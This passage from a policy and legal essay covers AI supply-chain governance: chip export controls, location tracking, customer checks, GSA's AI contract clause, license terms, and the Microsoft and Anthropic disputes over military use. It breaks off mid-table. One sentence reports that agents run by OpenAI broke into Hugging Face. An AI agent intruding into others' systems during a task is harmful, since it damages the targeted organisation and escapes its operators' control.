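Export law gives the government a stronger position, because a company that needs a license must accept the conditions attached to it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips worldwide and let some allied countries and large American cloud companies buy far more computing power than others. The rule also covered the trained parameters of certain AI models.

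The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. In between, the Commerce Department withdrew a different draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

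With its May 2025 announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security published eleven warning signs for chip sellers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, quotes several. One is a buyer that does not say where it will install the chips. Another is a buyer that cannot confirm that its data center has enough power and cooling to run them. A third is a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

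The bureau also recommends a closer look at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Egan and Heim consider 10 megawatts enough for a large training run and cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such sites worldwide, many of them without AI chips. Exporters could plausibly examine that many sites individually.

The warning signs matter because many export rules apply only to a seller that "knows" about a violation, and knowledge again includes being aware that a violation is highly likely. Suppose a reseller orders 2,000 chips for a building with enough power for 200. An exporter that ships them without asking questions cannot rely on the reseller's signed promise, because the power supply suggests that most of the chips are going elsewhere. In July 2025, one exporter incurred a $140 million penalty for violations that the bureau based partly on what the company had reason to know. The government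 did not have to trace the violations to an injury, which was the plaintiffs' main difficulty in the missile suits.

In January 2026 the bureau stopped refusing licenses to sell certain chips to China and began considering each application separately. The exporter must make the final recipient screen its own customers so that unauthorized users, especially those tied to foreign militaries, cannot reach the chips remotely. An American chipmaker's license therefore depends on how well a Chinese company checks clients the chipmaker may never deal with. Morgan Lewis adds that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export rules apply to them.

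### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in Malaysia that it might not have been allowed to buy. A new rule to close this gap took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

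According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, the rule requires a license from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

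Computing counts as significant above 12 million points of "total processing performance," a score based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. The score measures capacity at a given moment, whereas Egan and Heim would add up operations over time. A Chinese developer that rented 10,000 H200s in one data center would have 13 times the limit on the first day, so it could not avoid the limit by changing providers each month.

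A buyer might get around the limit by splitting 10,000 H200s among fourteen separate data centers, because each would hold only about 715. The rule counts data centers together if they are networked to work as a unified whole, as they would probably have to be to train one model. But an exporter that supplied only one of them might not know about the other thirteen.

Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Comments are open until January 19.

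Nvidia now reportedly requires "neoclouds," newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to list their customers and how much computing each one needs before it sells to them. Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays this from a report by The Information. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, a chipmaker can see at least one step further along the supply chain when its product is scarce enough for buyers to accept such terms. A maker of cheap catalog parts would find this much harder.

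### Where is the chip?

A list of customers does not show whether the chips have since been moved. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that sum would buy more than 60,000 chips. These are only allegations, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

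The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies and electronic location signals as possible methods.

One type of location signal relies on the speed of light. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives its reply 4 milliseconds later. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 400 kilometers away. A round trip to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. To fool the server, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key that identifies the chip and answer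 from a machine closer to Singapore.

A slow reply does not prove smuggling, since the network may be congested, and a chip that never goes online does not reply. But if a data center bought 1,000 chips and only 940 reply, an inspector knows to ask about the other 60.

Nvidia has objected to building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a switch for disabling chips remotely would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

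Reber's argument is strong against a remote off switch, because anyone who took control of it could shut down a hospital's computers. It is much weaker against a location check. Someone who broke into that system might learn where the chips are, which is a security concern, but could not turn them off. The claim that tracking may be infeasible is also somewhat weaker now. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

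On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which is free and had been optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses operating data and signal delays to judge whether chips are in authorized locations, and it covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to data centers (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). This policy makes it hard to argue that nobody can check where chips are, although it does not show that the checks will catch a skilled smuggler.

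Inspections work best unannounced, because a data center that knows the date can move evidence out before the inspectors arrive. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, notes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 called for "periodic" audits. That version would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security measures and let it choose the method.

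The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another of these bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and target remote access. Neither bill had become law by December 4.

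Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect. This is much closer to what Reber warned about, because a fault in the licensing system could stop legitimate customers' chips from working.

### Restricted models and false accounts

Customers can reach a model developer's servers from almost anywhere, so a location check does not help the developer. It can instead decide who may use which version of the model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for access. They use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

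Restricting access makes sense when the same request can be helpful or dangerous depending on who makes it. A hospital's security team may ask a model to find a weakness in its patient database so the team can repair it, and a ransomware gang may type the same words. A filter that checks only the request has to refuse both or help both, but an identity check can tell them apart.

In such a check, the developer has to establish that the hospital exists, that the applicant works there, and that the hospital has authority over the systems it wants to test. The developer can confirm the first in a public registry and the second with the hospital, but the third may change with every request. An approved employee can also share a password. The developer therefore still has to watch for misuse after it grants access.

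Ordinary accounts are much easier to obtain. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic said that a single network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. Spreading the exchanges this way is structuring again, with accounts in place of bank deposits, and a developer can detect it only by comparing accounts.

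Whether identity checks would have stopped these companies depends on the price of a false identity. At $5 each, 24,000 identities cost $120,000, which an AI company can easily afford. At $500 each, they cost $12 million, and the company might look for another source of training data. Stricter checks raise that price, but honest customers also have to go through them.

### Privacy, cost and rival suppliers

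Customer checks create records that other people may want. A provider that followed Egan and Heim's list would hold the home addresses and identity numbers of its customers' owners, which a thief could use for fraud. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have collected less about each person but from far more people, including any journalist who rented a small server to publish leaked documents. The bureau asked whether providers should have to delete the records of accounts that only Americans own and use.

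Businesses have secrets to protect as well. A neocloud that gives Nvidia its customer list reveals who its best customers are and how fast they are growing. Nvidia also rents out computing, so the neocloud has reason to worry about how Nvidia will use the list. An independent auditor could check the names against a list of banned companies and tell Nvidia only whether the neocloud passed.

The cost of checking customers depends mainly on how many a rule covers. A provider with a million foreign accounts would spend $10 million on basic checks at $10 each, but only $600,000 on thorough investigations of its 30 largest customers at $20,000 each. The cheaper program would probably find a foreign military training a large model, but it would miss a criminal who rents one server to send fraudulent emails. Egan and Heim suggest combining light checks for everyone with thorough checks for customers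 above the threshold.

The other objection, raised by some companies and groups that commented on an early version of the 2024 proposal, is that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Others thought the rule would fail because skilled hackers know how to pass identity checks. If both are right, American providers would lose honest customers without keeping out dishonest ones. Egan and Heim therefore want other countries to adopt the same standards, as they have for banks.

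Rules attached to chips are harder to escape than rules for American cloud companies, since they still apply when the chip is in a foreign data center. They work only while rival chips are worse or harder to get. Opponents of the Chip Security Act fear that it will hurt exports. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued to Congress that reliable checks would instead speed up export approvals and increase sales. All three develop location technology and would profit from the bill, as they pointed out.

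### Knowing the customer and knowing the system

The triage clinic would pass every check described so far, because its owners are local doctors, no government has sanctioned them, and the chips that run its chatbot are in an approved building in Virginia. The chatbot can still tell a stroke patient to rest at home. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so no customer had hidden its identity from the company.

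Customer checks deal with people who want to misuse a system. They do little to prevent failures when the user means well, which would cause most of the injuries in a clinic. The export rules are an extreme case because they depend on a company's nationality. The November rule applies equally to a Chinese retailer that uses 1,000 H200s abroad to recommend shoes and a laboratory that uses them to design missiles.

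Even so, a good customer list can make a system safer if the supplier also asks what each customer uses the system for. Suppose the model developer discovers that its model misses strokes when patients write in Spanish. If it knows which 400 of its million customers use the model for triage, it can call them the same day. Otherwise it has to send a notice to everyone, which many of the clinics will overlook.

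But asking about a customer's purpose also carries the legal risk that discourages distributors from investigating their resellers. A developer that records "emergency triage" beside the clinic's name can hardly deny that it foresaw medical use. The rules on chips and cloud computing mostly concern who the customer is and whether it threatens national security, so a supplier can comply fully and still avoid learning that its model advises patients. A legislature that wants suppliers to ask could protect them when they act on the answers. For example, it could bar plaintiffs from using a developer's record of the clinic's purpose to prove negligence if the developer promptly warned the clinic about the fault.

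## The US government's AI contract clause and duties passed down the supply chain

A buyer can ask for things that the export rules leave out, such as a warning when a model gets worse at its job. It usually does so in a contract, which normally binds only the firms that agreed to it. The triage clinic could not enforce a contract with the integrator against the model developer.

Large buyers deal with this through flow-down clauses, which require a contractor to impose the same duty on the next firm in the chain. For example, the clinic can make the integrator promise to report security breaches within 72 hours and to get the same promise from every supplier that handles patients' messages. The developer then owes the duty to the integrator, which owes it to the clinic. If the developer reports late, the clinic can sue the integrator, which can sue the developer. If a firm in the middle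 doesn't pass the duty on, the clause doesn't bind the firms beyond it.

The name "flow-down" is a little confusing for AI, because passing the duty down through the subcontracts moves it up the supply chain, toward the firm that trained the model.

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for much of the US government, wrote a contract clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001. It published drafts in March and June and adopted a much-changed version in September.

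### The March draft

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government, responsible for its AI provider's compliance. The draft defined a "Service Provider" as any firm that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system but was not a party to the contract. The prime contractor could therefore be in breach because of a company that did not know the contract existed.

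GSA also wanted the clause to override any conflicting commercial agreement of the contractor or the service provider ("this clause controls"). The override binds the contractor, which signed the contract, but a developer that did not sign can still enforce its own terms against its customer. A firm bound by both the clause and the developer's terms may have to break one to comply with the other.

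Such a conflict was likely because suppliers' policies often forbid some lawful uses, while the draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The draft also prohibited the AI from refusing a task because of the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies." Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that GSA released the draft soon after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over similar wording.

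The ban on refusals in GSA's draft had a large exception. It would not have covered refusals a model learned in training, because GSA did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. It would have covered refusals caused by a separate filter or by the integrator's standing instructions. Contractors would often need the developer's help to tell which kind of refusal they were seeing.

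### The June draft and the clause GSA adopted

GSA published the second draft on June 17. The Federal Register lists it as a proposed rule, but GSA describes it in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) as a request for comments before any "deviation and/or formal rulemaking." Letson, Fuentes and Delmare compare the June draft with the March text in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026).

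The new draft covered only large language models. It named four supplier roles (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider) and added a companion clause for each. The prime contractor had to pass the right clause to each supplier, and a firm with two roles received both clauses. Alternatively, the contractor could collect attestations, signed statements that a supplier meets the requirements.

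GSA also narrowed the license to the work described in the contract or order. For example, an agency that bought a chatbot for triage could no longer claim a right to use it to review visa applications. The ban on refusals stayed largely the same, according to Letson and colleagues.

On September 28, GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation," a policy that departs from the agency's published purchasing regulations. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the effective date was October 19, but that contracting officers could use the policy earlier and could also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to put it into its main catalog of government-wide contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

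| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers behind the prime contractor | Prime contractor responsible for any service provider's compliance | Companion clauses for four roles, or attestations; prime contractor must exercise due diligence | Flow-down to AI subcontractors that handle government data; prime contractor must use best efforts to vet them |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed | Foreign-control rules need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components, but open-weight models get no such exception |
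| Behavior of the model | Truthful and politically neutral | The same, with no partisan judgments added through training data or instructions | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Cost of shutting the system down after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The most important change for suppliers is that flow-down duties now depend on who handles government data. Nvidia had asked for this, writing that obligations should follow the data, "not the model's authorship." The final clause covers a developer that hosts its model, because the government's prompts pass through the developer's servers, but its definition of a subcontractor excludes a developer that publishes a model's weights and never sees a prompt. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had called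 the flow-down duties unworkable for such developers.

This is a sensible way to protect data, because a firm that holds no data cannot leak it. It is less suitable for rules about how a model behaves. An open-weight model that fails to detect strokes will fail no matter whose servers it runs on, and the company that trained it may be the only one able to explain why.

### Unbiased AI principles

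The rules on behavior came from an executive order that President Trump issued in July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office then told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

Under GSA's March draft, the contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI answered factual questions truthfully, acknowledged uncertainty, and did not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion." If the government ended the contract because the contractor had not followed these principles, the contractor would pay to shut the system down.

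Truthfulness is easier to test than neutrality. An agency can ask a model 1,000 factual questions with known answers and count the mistakes, although a model that answers correctly today may not do so tomorrow. Tests of neutrality have no agreed set of correct answers. If an agency asks whether a tax cut was fair and the model lists arguments on both sides, one examiner may consider the answer balanced, while another considers it biased because of which argument came first.

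GSA reserved the right to run its own tests and keep the questions and methods secret. If it rejects 60 of a model's 1,000 answers, a contractor that does not know which 60, or how many failures GSA will accept, cannot easily fix the problem. The June draft improved on this by requiring the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to correct the fault before terminating, and to explain any decision to terminate.

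The trade association BSA objected in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that firms building on someone else's model cannot change its performance. That is only partly true. An integrator can rewrite the standing instructions and choose which documents the model consults, both of which the June draft expressly covered, but it cannot retrain the model. If a fault comes from training, the contractor's main remedy is to switch to another model, which may have faults of its own.

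BSA proposed instead that the government be ultimately responsible for applying the principles to models it operates. This might suit an agency that chooses and configures a model itself, but a small agency that buys a finished chatbot would know less about it than anyone else in the supply chain.

The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles." Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the executive order remains in force, and contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles if asked.

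The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content," a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts. A separate provision may give officials more leverage than this wording does. The June draft let the government suspend a model until its problems were fixed, but the final clause lets it suspend the model at any time.

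The rule about uncertainty could be useful in a clinic, where a chatbot should admit that it cannot tell a stroke from a migraine. But "reasonable efforts" only requires a contractor to try, so one that tested the chatbot properly and still missed a dangerous failure might not have broken its contract.

### Tracing one incident report

Suppose the triage clinic belongs to a federal agency. It buys the chatbot from a reseller that holds a GSA contract, the reseller buys it from the integrator, and the integrator uses the model through a $60,000-a-year account it opened on the developer's website. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer discovers that an intruder has been reading customers' stored prompts.

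Under the March draft, the contractor or service provider had to report a confirmed or suspected incident to the government within 72 hours of discovering it. It then had to send daily updates until it resolved the problem, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

The duty passes down the first two links in the supply chain. The reseller agreed to the clause when it took the government's contract. The integrator wants the sale, so it signs a subcontract with the same deadline.

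The third link is the integrator's online agreement with the developer. Suppose it requires the developer only to tell customers about confirmed breaches "without undue delay." The integrator emails the government's clause to the developer and asks it to sign. The developer has a million customers on the same terms and no reason to negotiate over one small account, so it sends an automated reply.

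The developer spends a week confirming what happened and writes to its customers the following Monday at 9 a.m. The integrator calls the reseller at noon, and the reseller reports to the agency at 2 p.m. The integrator and reseller together take five hours, but the report is 101 hours late if the deadline is counted from when the developer discovered the intrusion.

Under the March draft, the reseller would have been responsible for the delay. It could seek compensation from the integrator, which had promised to report within 72 hours. The integrator probably could not recover anything from the developer and would bear the cost itself. The developer knew about the intrusion on the first day, but a week to confirm a complicated breach may not be an "undue" delay, so it may not have broken any promise.

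In its comments on the June draft, BSA writes that contractors "generally have no contractual leverage over LLM Developers" and do not sign a new agreement with the developer for each government job. It adds that open-source developers will not accept special government terms under any circumstances.

The point about open-source developers is hard to dispute, but there is some reason to doubt the broader claim. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft as well as companies that build on other firms' models. A large developer could write one set of federal terms and offer it to every customer that sells to the government, though it may prefer not to for business reasons.

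BSA would let contractors rely on a supplier's security reports and certificates unless they actually knew of a violation, and would start the 72-hour reporting period only when someone had confirmed a reportable incident. This would be fairer to the reseller, but it would not help get the report to the agency on time, because the developer still would not have promised to send one.

The final clause moves partway toward BSA's position. The prime contractor must use best efforts to choose and oversee its subcontractors, and must tell the contracting officer about a material violation within 72 hours. The contractor can show compliance through flow-downs, attestations and records of its checks. The clause also overrides the contractor's click-through terms, but it cannot override the developer's terms with the integrator, since the government is not a party to that agreement either.

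A hosted model handles government data, so the integrator still needs the developer's agreement. If the developer refuses, the integrator could rent the same model from a cloud provider that accepts federal terms. This works only if the cloud provider runs the model on its own machines, where it can detect an intruder itself. The integrator could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers and take over intrusion detection.

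BSA points to a provision in the defense authorization act for 2026 that will stop the Pentagon from requiring flow-down clauses in subcontracts for commercial products unless the clauses are on an official list. The limit does not apply to GSA, but Pentagon offices order through GSA's contracts. Once the list exists, a developer could owe a duty on a civilian agency's order but not on a military order under the same contract.

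Even if the reporting duty had reached every supplier, it would not have covered the failure that matters most to patients, which is harmful advice. The March draft took its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A chatbot that tells a veteran with slurred speech to rest at home would not meet that definition, because no information has been leaked, corrupted or lost.

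The closest duty, which appears in all three versions, requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days about a model change that materially weakens safety guardrails or makes the answers less truthful. If a new model version starts missing strokes and someone notices, the contractor should report it. The rule does not apply if the model has always missed strokes when patients write in Spanish, because nothing has changed.

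The March draft required a channel through which agencies could report "operational concerns" to the contractor without classifying them as incidents. The contractor did not have to forward these concerns to the developer, so the channel would have been only a start on the route back up the supply chain that Brown called for.

### Terms that suppliers impose on their customers

Commercial contracts usually carry duties in the opposite direction. The developer writes an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses, and makes the integrator responsible for how its own customers behave. The integrator then copies the restrictions into its contract with the clinic. This flow-down works better than the government's because the developer controls something everyone below it needs.

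The developer of a hosted model can enforce the policy without going to court by warning the integrator, blocking certain requests or closing the account. A wrongful suspension might breach the developer's contract, but most standard terms give the developer wide discretion. Patients may lose a working chatbot because of what another of the integrator's customers did.

Open-weight models need a different method of enforcement. Meta's April 2025 license for Llama 4 requires anyone who redistributes the model to include a copy of the license. Meta's acceptable use policy is "incorporated by reference" into the license, so breaking the policy also breaks the license. The policy forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine and requires users to disclose their systems' known dangers to end users. Only companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model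 must ask for a separate license.

If a clinic's integrator breaks these rules, Meta can terminate the license and require the integrator to delete the model. If the integrator keeps using it, Meta can sue for breach of contract and probably for copyright infringement. But Meta may not know about the violation, because the model runs on the integrator's machines and sends no data back to Meta. A license that bans dangerous medical uses may therefore go unenforced until the news reports a patient's injury.

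The same license limits what Meta, as the supplier, owes in return. Meta provides the model "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it works for a particular purpose, so an integrator cannot easily claim that Meta promised a model fit for triage. The license also excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses.

Contracts for paid services often include a liability cap, which limits what either side can recover from the other. A common cap is the amount the customer paid in fees over the previous 12 months. Some contracts exempt certain claims from the cap, and a large customer may be able to negotiate a higher one.

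An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or damages. Developers often promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but they are much less likely to cover claims for physical injury. Customers commonly agree to cover claims arising from their own use of the model. The Llama license, for example, requires users to indemnify Meta against "any claim by any third party" arising from their use or distribution of the model.

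Together, these terms can leave the integrator with almost the whole cost of an accident. Suppose a stroke patient's family wins $3 million from the integrator, and tests show that the fault was in the developer's hosted model. The integrator then sues the developer, which it pays $60,000 a year. If the disclaimer defeats the contract claim, the integrator gets nothing. If the claim succeeds but the cap applies, the integrator gets $60,000, or 2 percent of what it paid the family. If the family had collected the $3 million from the developer instead, a broad indemnity might let the developer demand the full amount from the integrator.

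State law may soften this result. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an indemnity that covers a firm's own carelessness unless the wording is very clear, and they disagree about when a cap also limits one defendant's claim for contribution from another. The indemnity would be worthless if the integrator went bankrupt, so a developer that relies on small customers to pay for large accidents has much less protection than its contract suggests.

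Under the government's cap, the prime contractor could owe up to $1 million for shutting the system down if the agency terminates a $4 million order for cause. An integrator that has promised to reimburse the reseller would owe that amount too, but its own claim against the developer might be limited to $60,000.

| Term | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | The government, against the prime contractor | Suspension, termination and shutdown costs of up to 25 percent of the order |
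| Flowed-down duty | The firm that obtained the promise | Damages, up to any cap in that contract |
| Acceptable use policy for a hosted model | The developer or reseller that imposed it | Loss of access, and possibly damages |
| Llama license | Meta | Loss of the license, and a lawsuit if the user carries on |
| Indemnity | The firm that received the promise | The full claim, if the other firm can pay |

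A false statement to the government can be more expensive than any of these breaches, so a reseller has good reason to read an attestation before passing it on. A contractor that knowingly submits a false certification to get paid may be liable under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

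### The patient's position

The patient agreed to none of these contracts, so she generally cannot enforce their promises, and the firms cannot use the contracts' limits against her. Under the Restatement of product liability law, disclaimers and limits on remedies do not bar a valid claim over a new product that injures someone. European law also voids such limits against the injured person.

An exception lets outsiders enforce a contract that was meant to benefit them, but it is difficult to use with government contracts, which usually serve the public in some way. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug makers had agreed with the federal government to limit the prices they charged certain health clinics. The clinics sued, saying they had been overcharged, and the US Supreme Court ruled that they could not enforce the agreements. A patient has a weaker case than the clinics did,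 because GSA's clause mainly protects the government's data and barely mentions the people a model advises.

If she opens the chatbot herself and clicks "I agree," she becomes a party to the integrator's terms, which may require private arbitration or include a limit on her compensation. Courts are often unwilling to enforce a waiver of liability for careless medical treatment, but they are more likely to enforce an arbitration clause. If her family members bring their own claims, the terms may not bind them, since they did not agree to them.

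The contracts may still give her evidence. A flow-down clause that the developer accepted for the clinic's chatbot can show that the developer foresaw medical use, as can a customer record marked "emergency triage." If the developer sent the integrator a notice that the latest version was worse at recognizing strokes, her lawyers can ask for the notice and find out who read it. A developer's lawyers will see this risk, which gives them another reason to keep the integrator on the standard online agreement.

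## Microsoft, Anthropic and limits on military and intelligence use

A supplier's acceptable use policy is hard to enforce against a defense ministry, which works in secret and can often find another supplier. Microsoft and Anthropic have both tried to enforce theirs. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that intercepted phone calls were stored on its cloud. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for two purposes, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. That dispute also prompted the GSA clause on "any lawful Government purpose."

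### Intercepted calls in a Dutch data center

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' mobile phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022. Leaked documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

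Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel's defense ministry. In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, it said it had interviewed dozens of staff, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the August investigation, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, on how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and on its use of AI services. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, and staff emails and messages, and had not opened the ministry's files.

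These records could show who the customer was, what it bought, how much it used and where. Only the journalists' sources could say that the files were phone calls, whose calls they were and what officers did with them. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments. His statement did not confirm that anyone had used the recordings to plan airstrikes.

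Even so, a provider can learn a good deal from billing records. Suppose a ministry says it needs storage for the personnel files of 200,000 employees, at 50 megabytes each, or 10 terabytes in total. If it uses 11,500 terabytes, the provider cannot tell whether the rest is phone calls or satellite images, but it has good reason to ask. If the same account also buys large amounts of Arabic speech transcription, the provider can ask specifically about phone calls.

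This makes the May review look weak. Microsoft presumably had most of the storage records by then, since the unit had reportedly been using the system for three years. Microsoft did not know what was in the files because of its privacy commitments, but those commitments don't explain why it failed to ask about the files' size.

Microsoft disabled some of one unit's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with the ministry and continued its cybersecurity work in Israel. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, before Microsoft disabled the subscriptions, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

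### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The military uses it through other companies' platforms, mainly Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic makes a version called Claude Gov for national security customers.

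Most of what is publicly known about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

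In the fall of 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and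 the other as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The department's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

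### What Anthropic could see or change

In a four-page memo that was the department's main written justification, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." Lin found that Anthropic could do neither.

Anthropic hands the model to the department or to one of its main contractors and takes no part in running it. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on government systems. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. The model does not change by itself, so Anthropic would have to train a replacement to change its behavior. The department and outside cloud providers would test the replacement before anyone used it.

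| | Microsoft and the Israeli unit | Anthropic and the US military |
|---|---|---|
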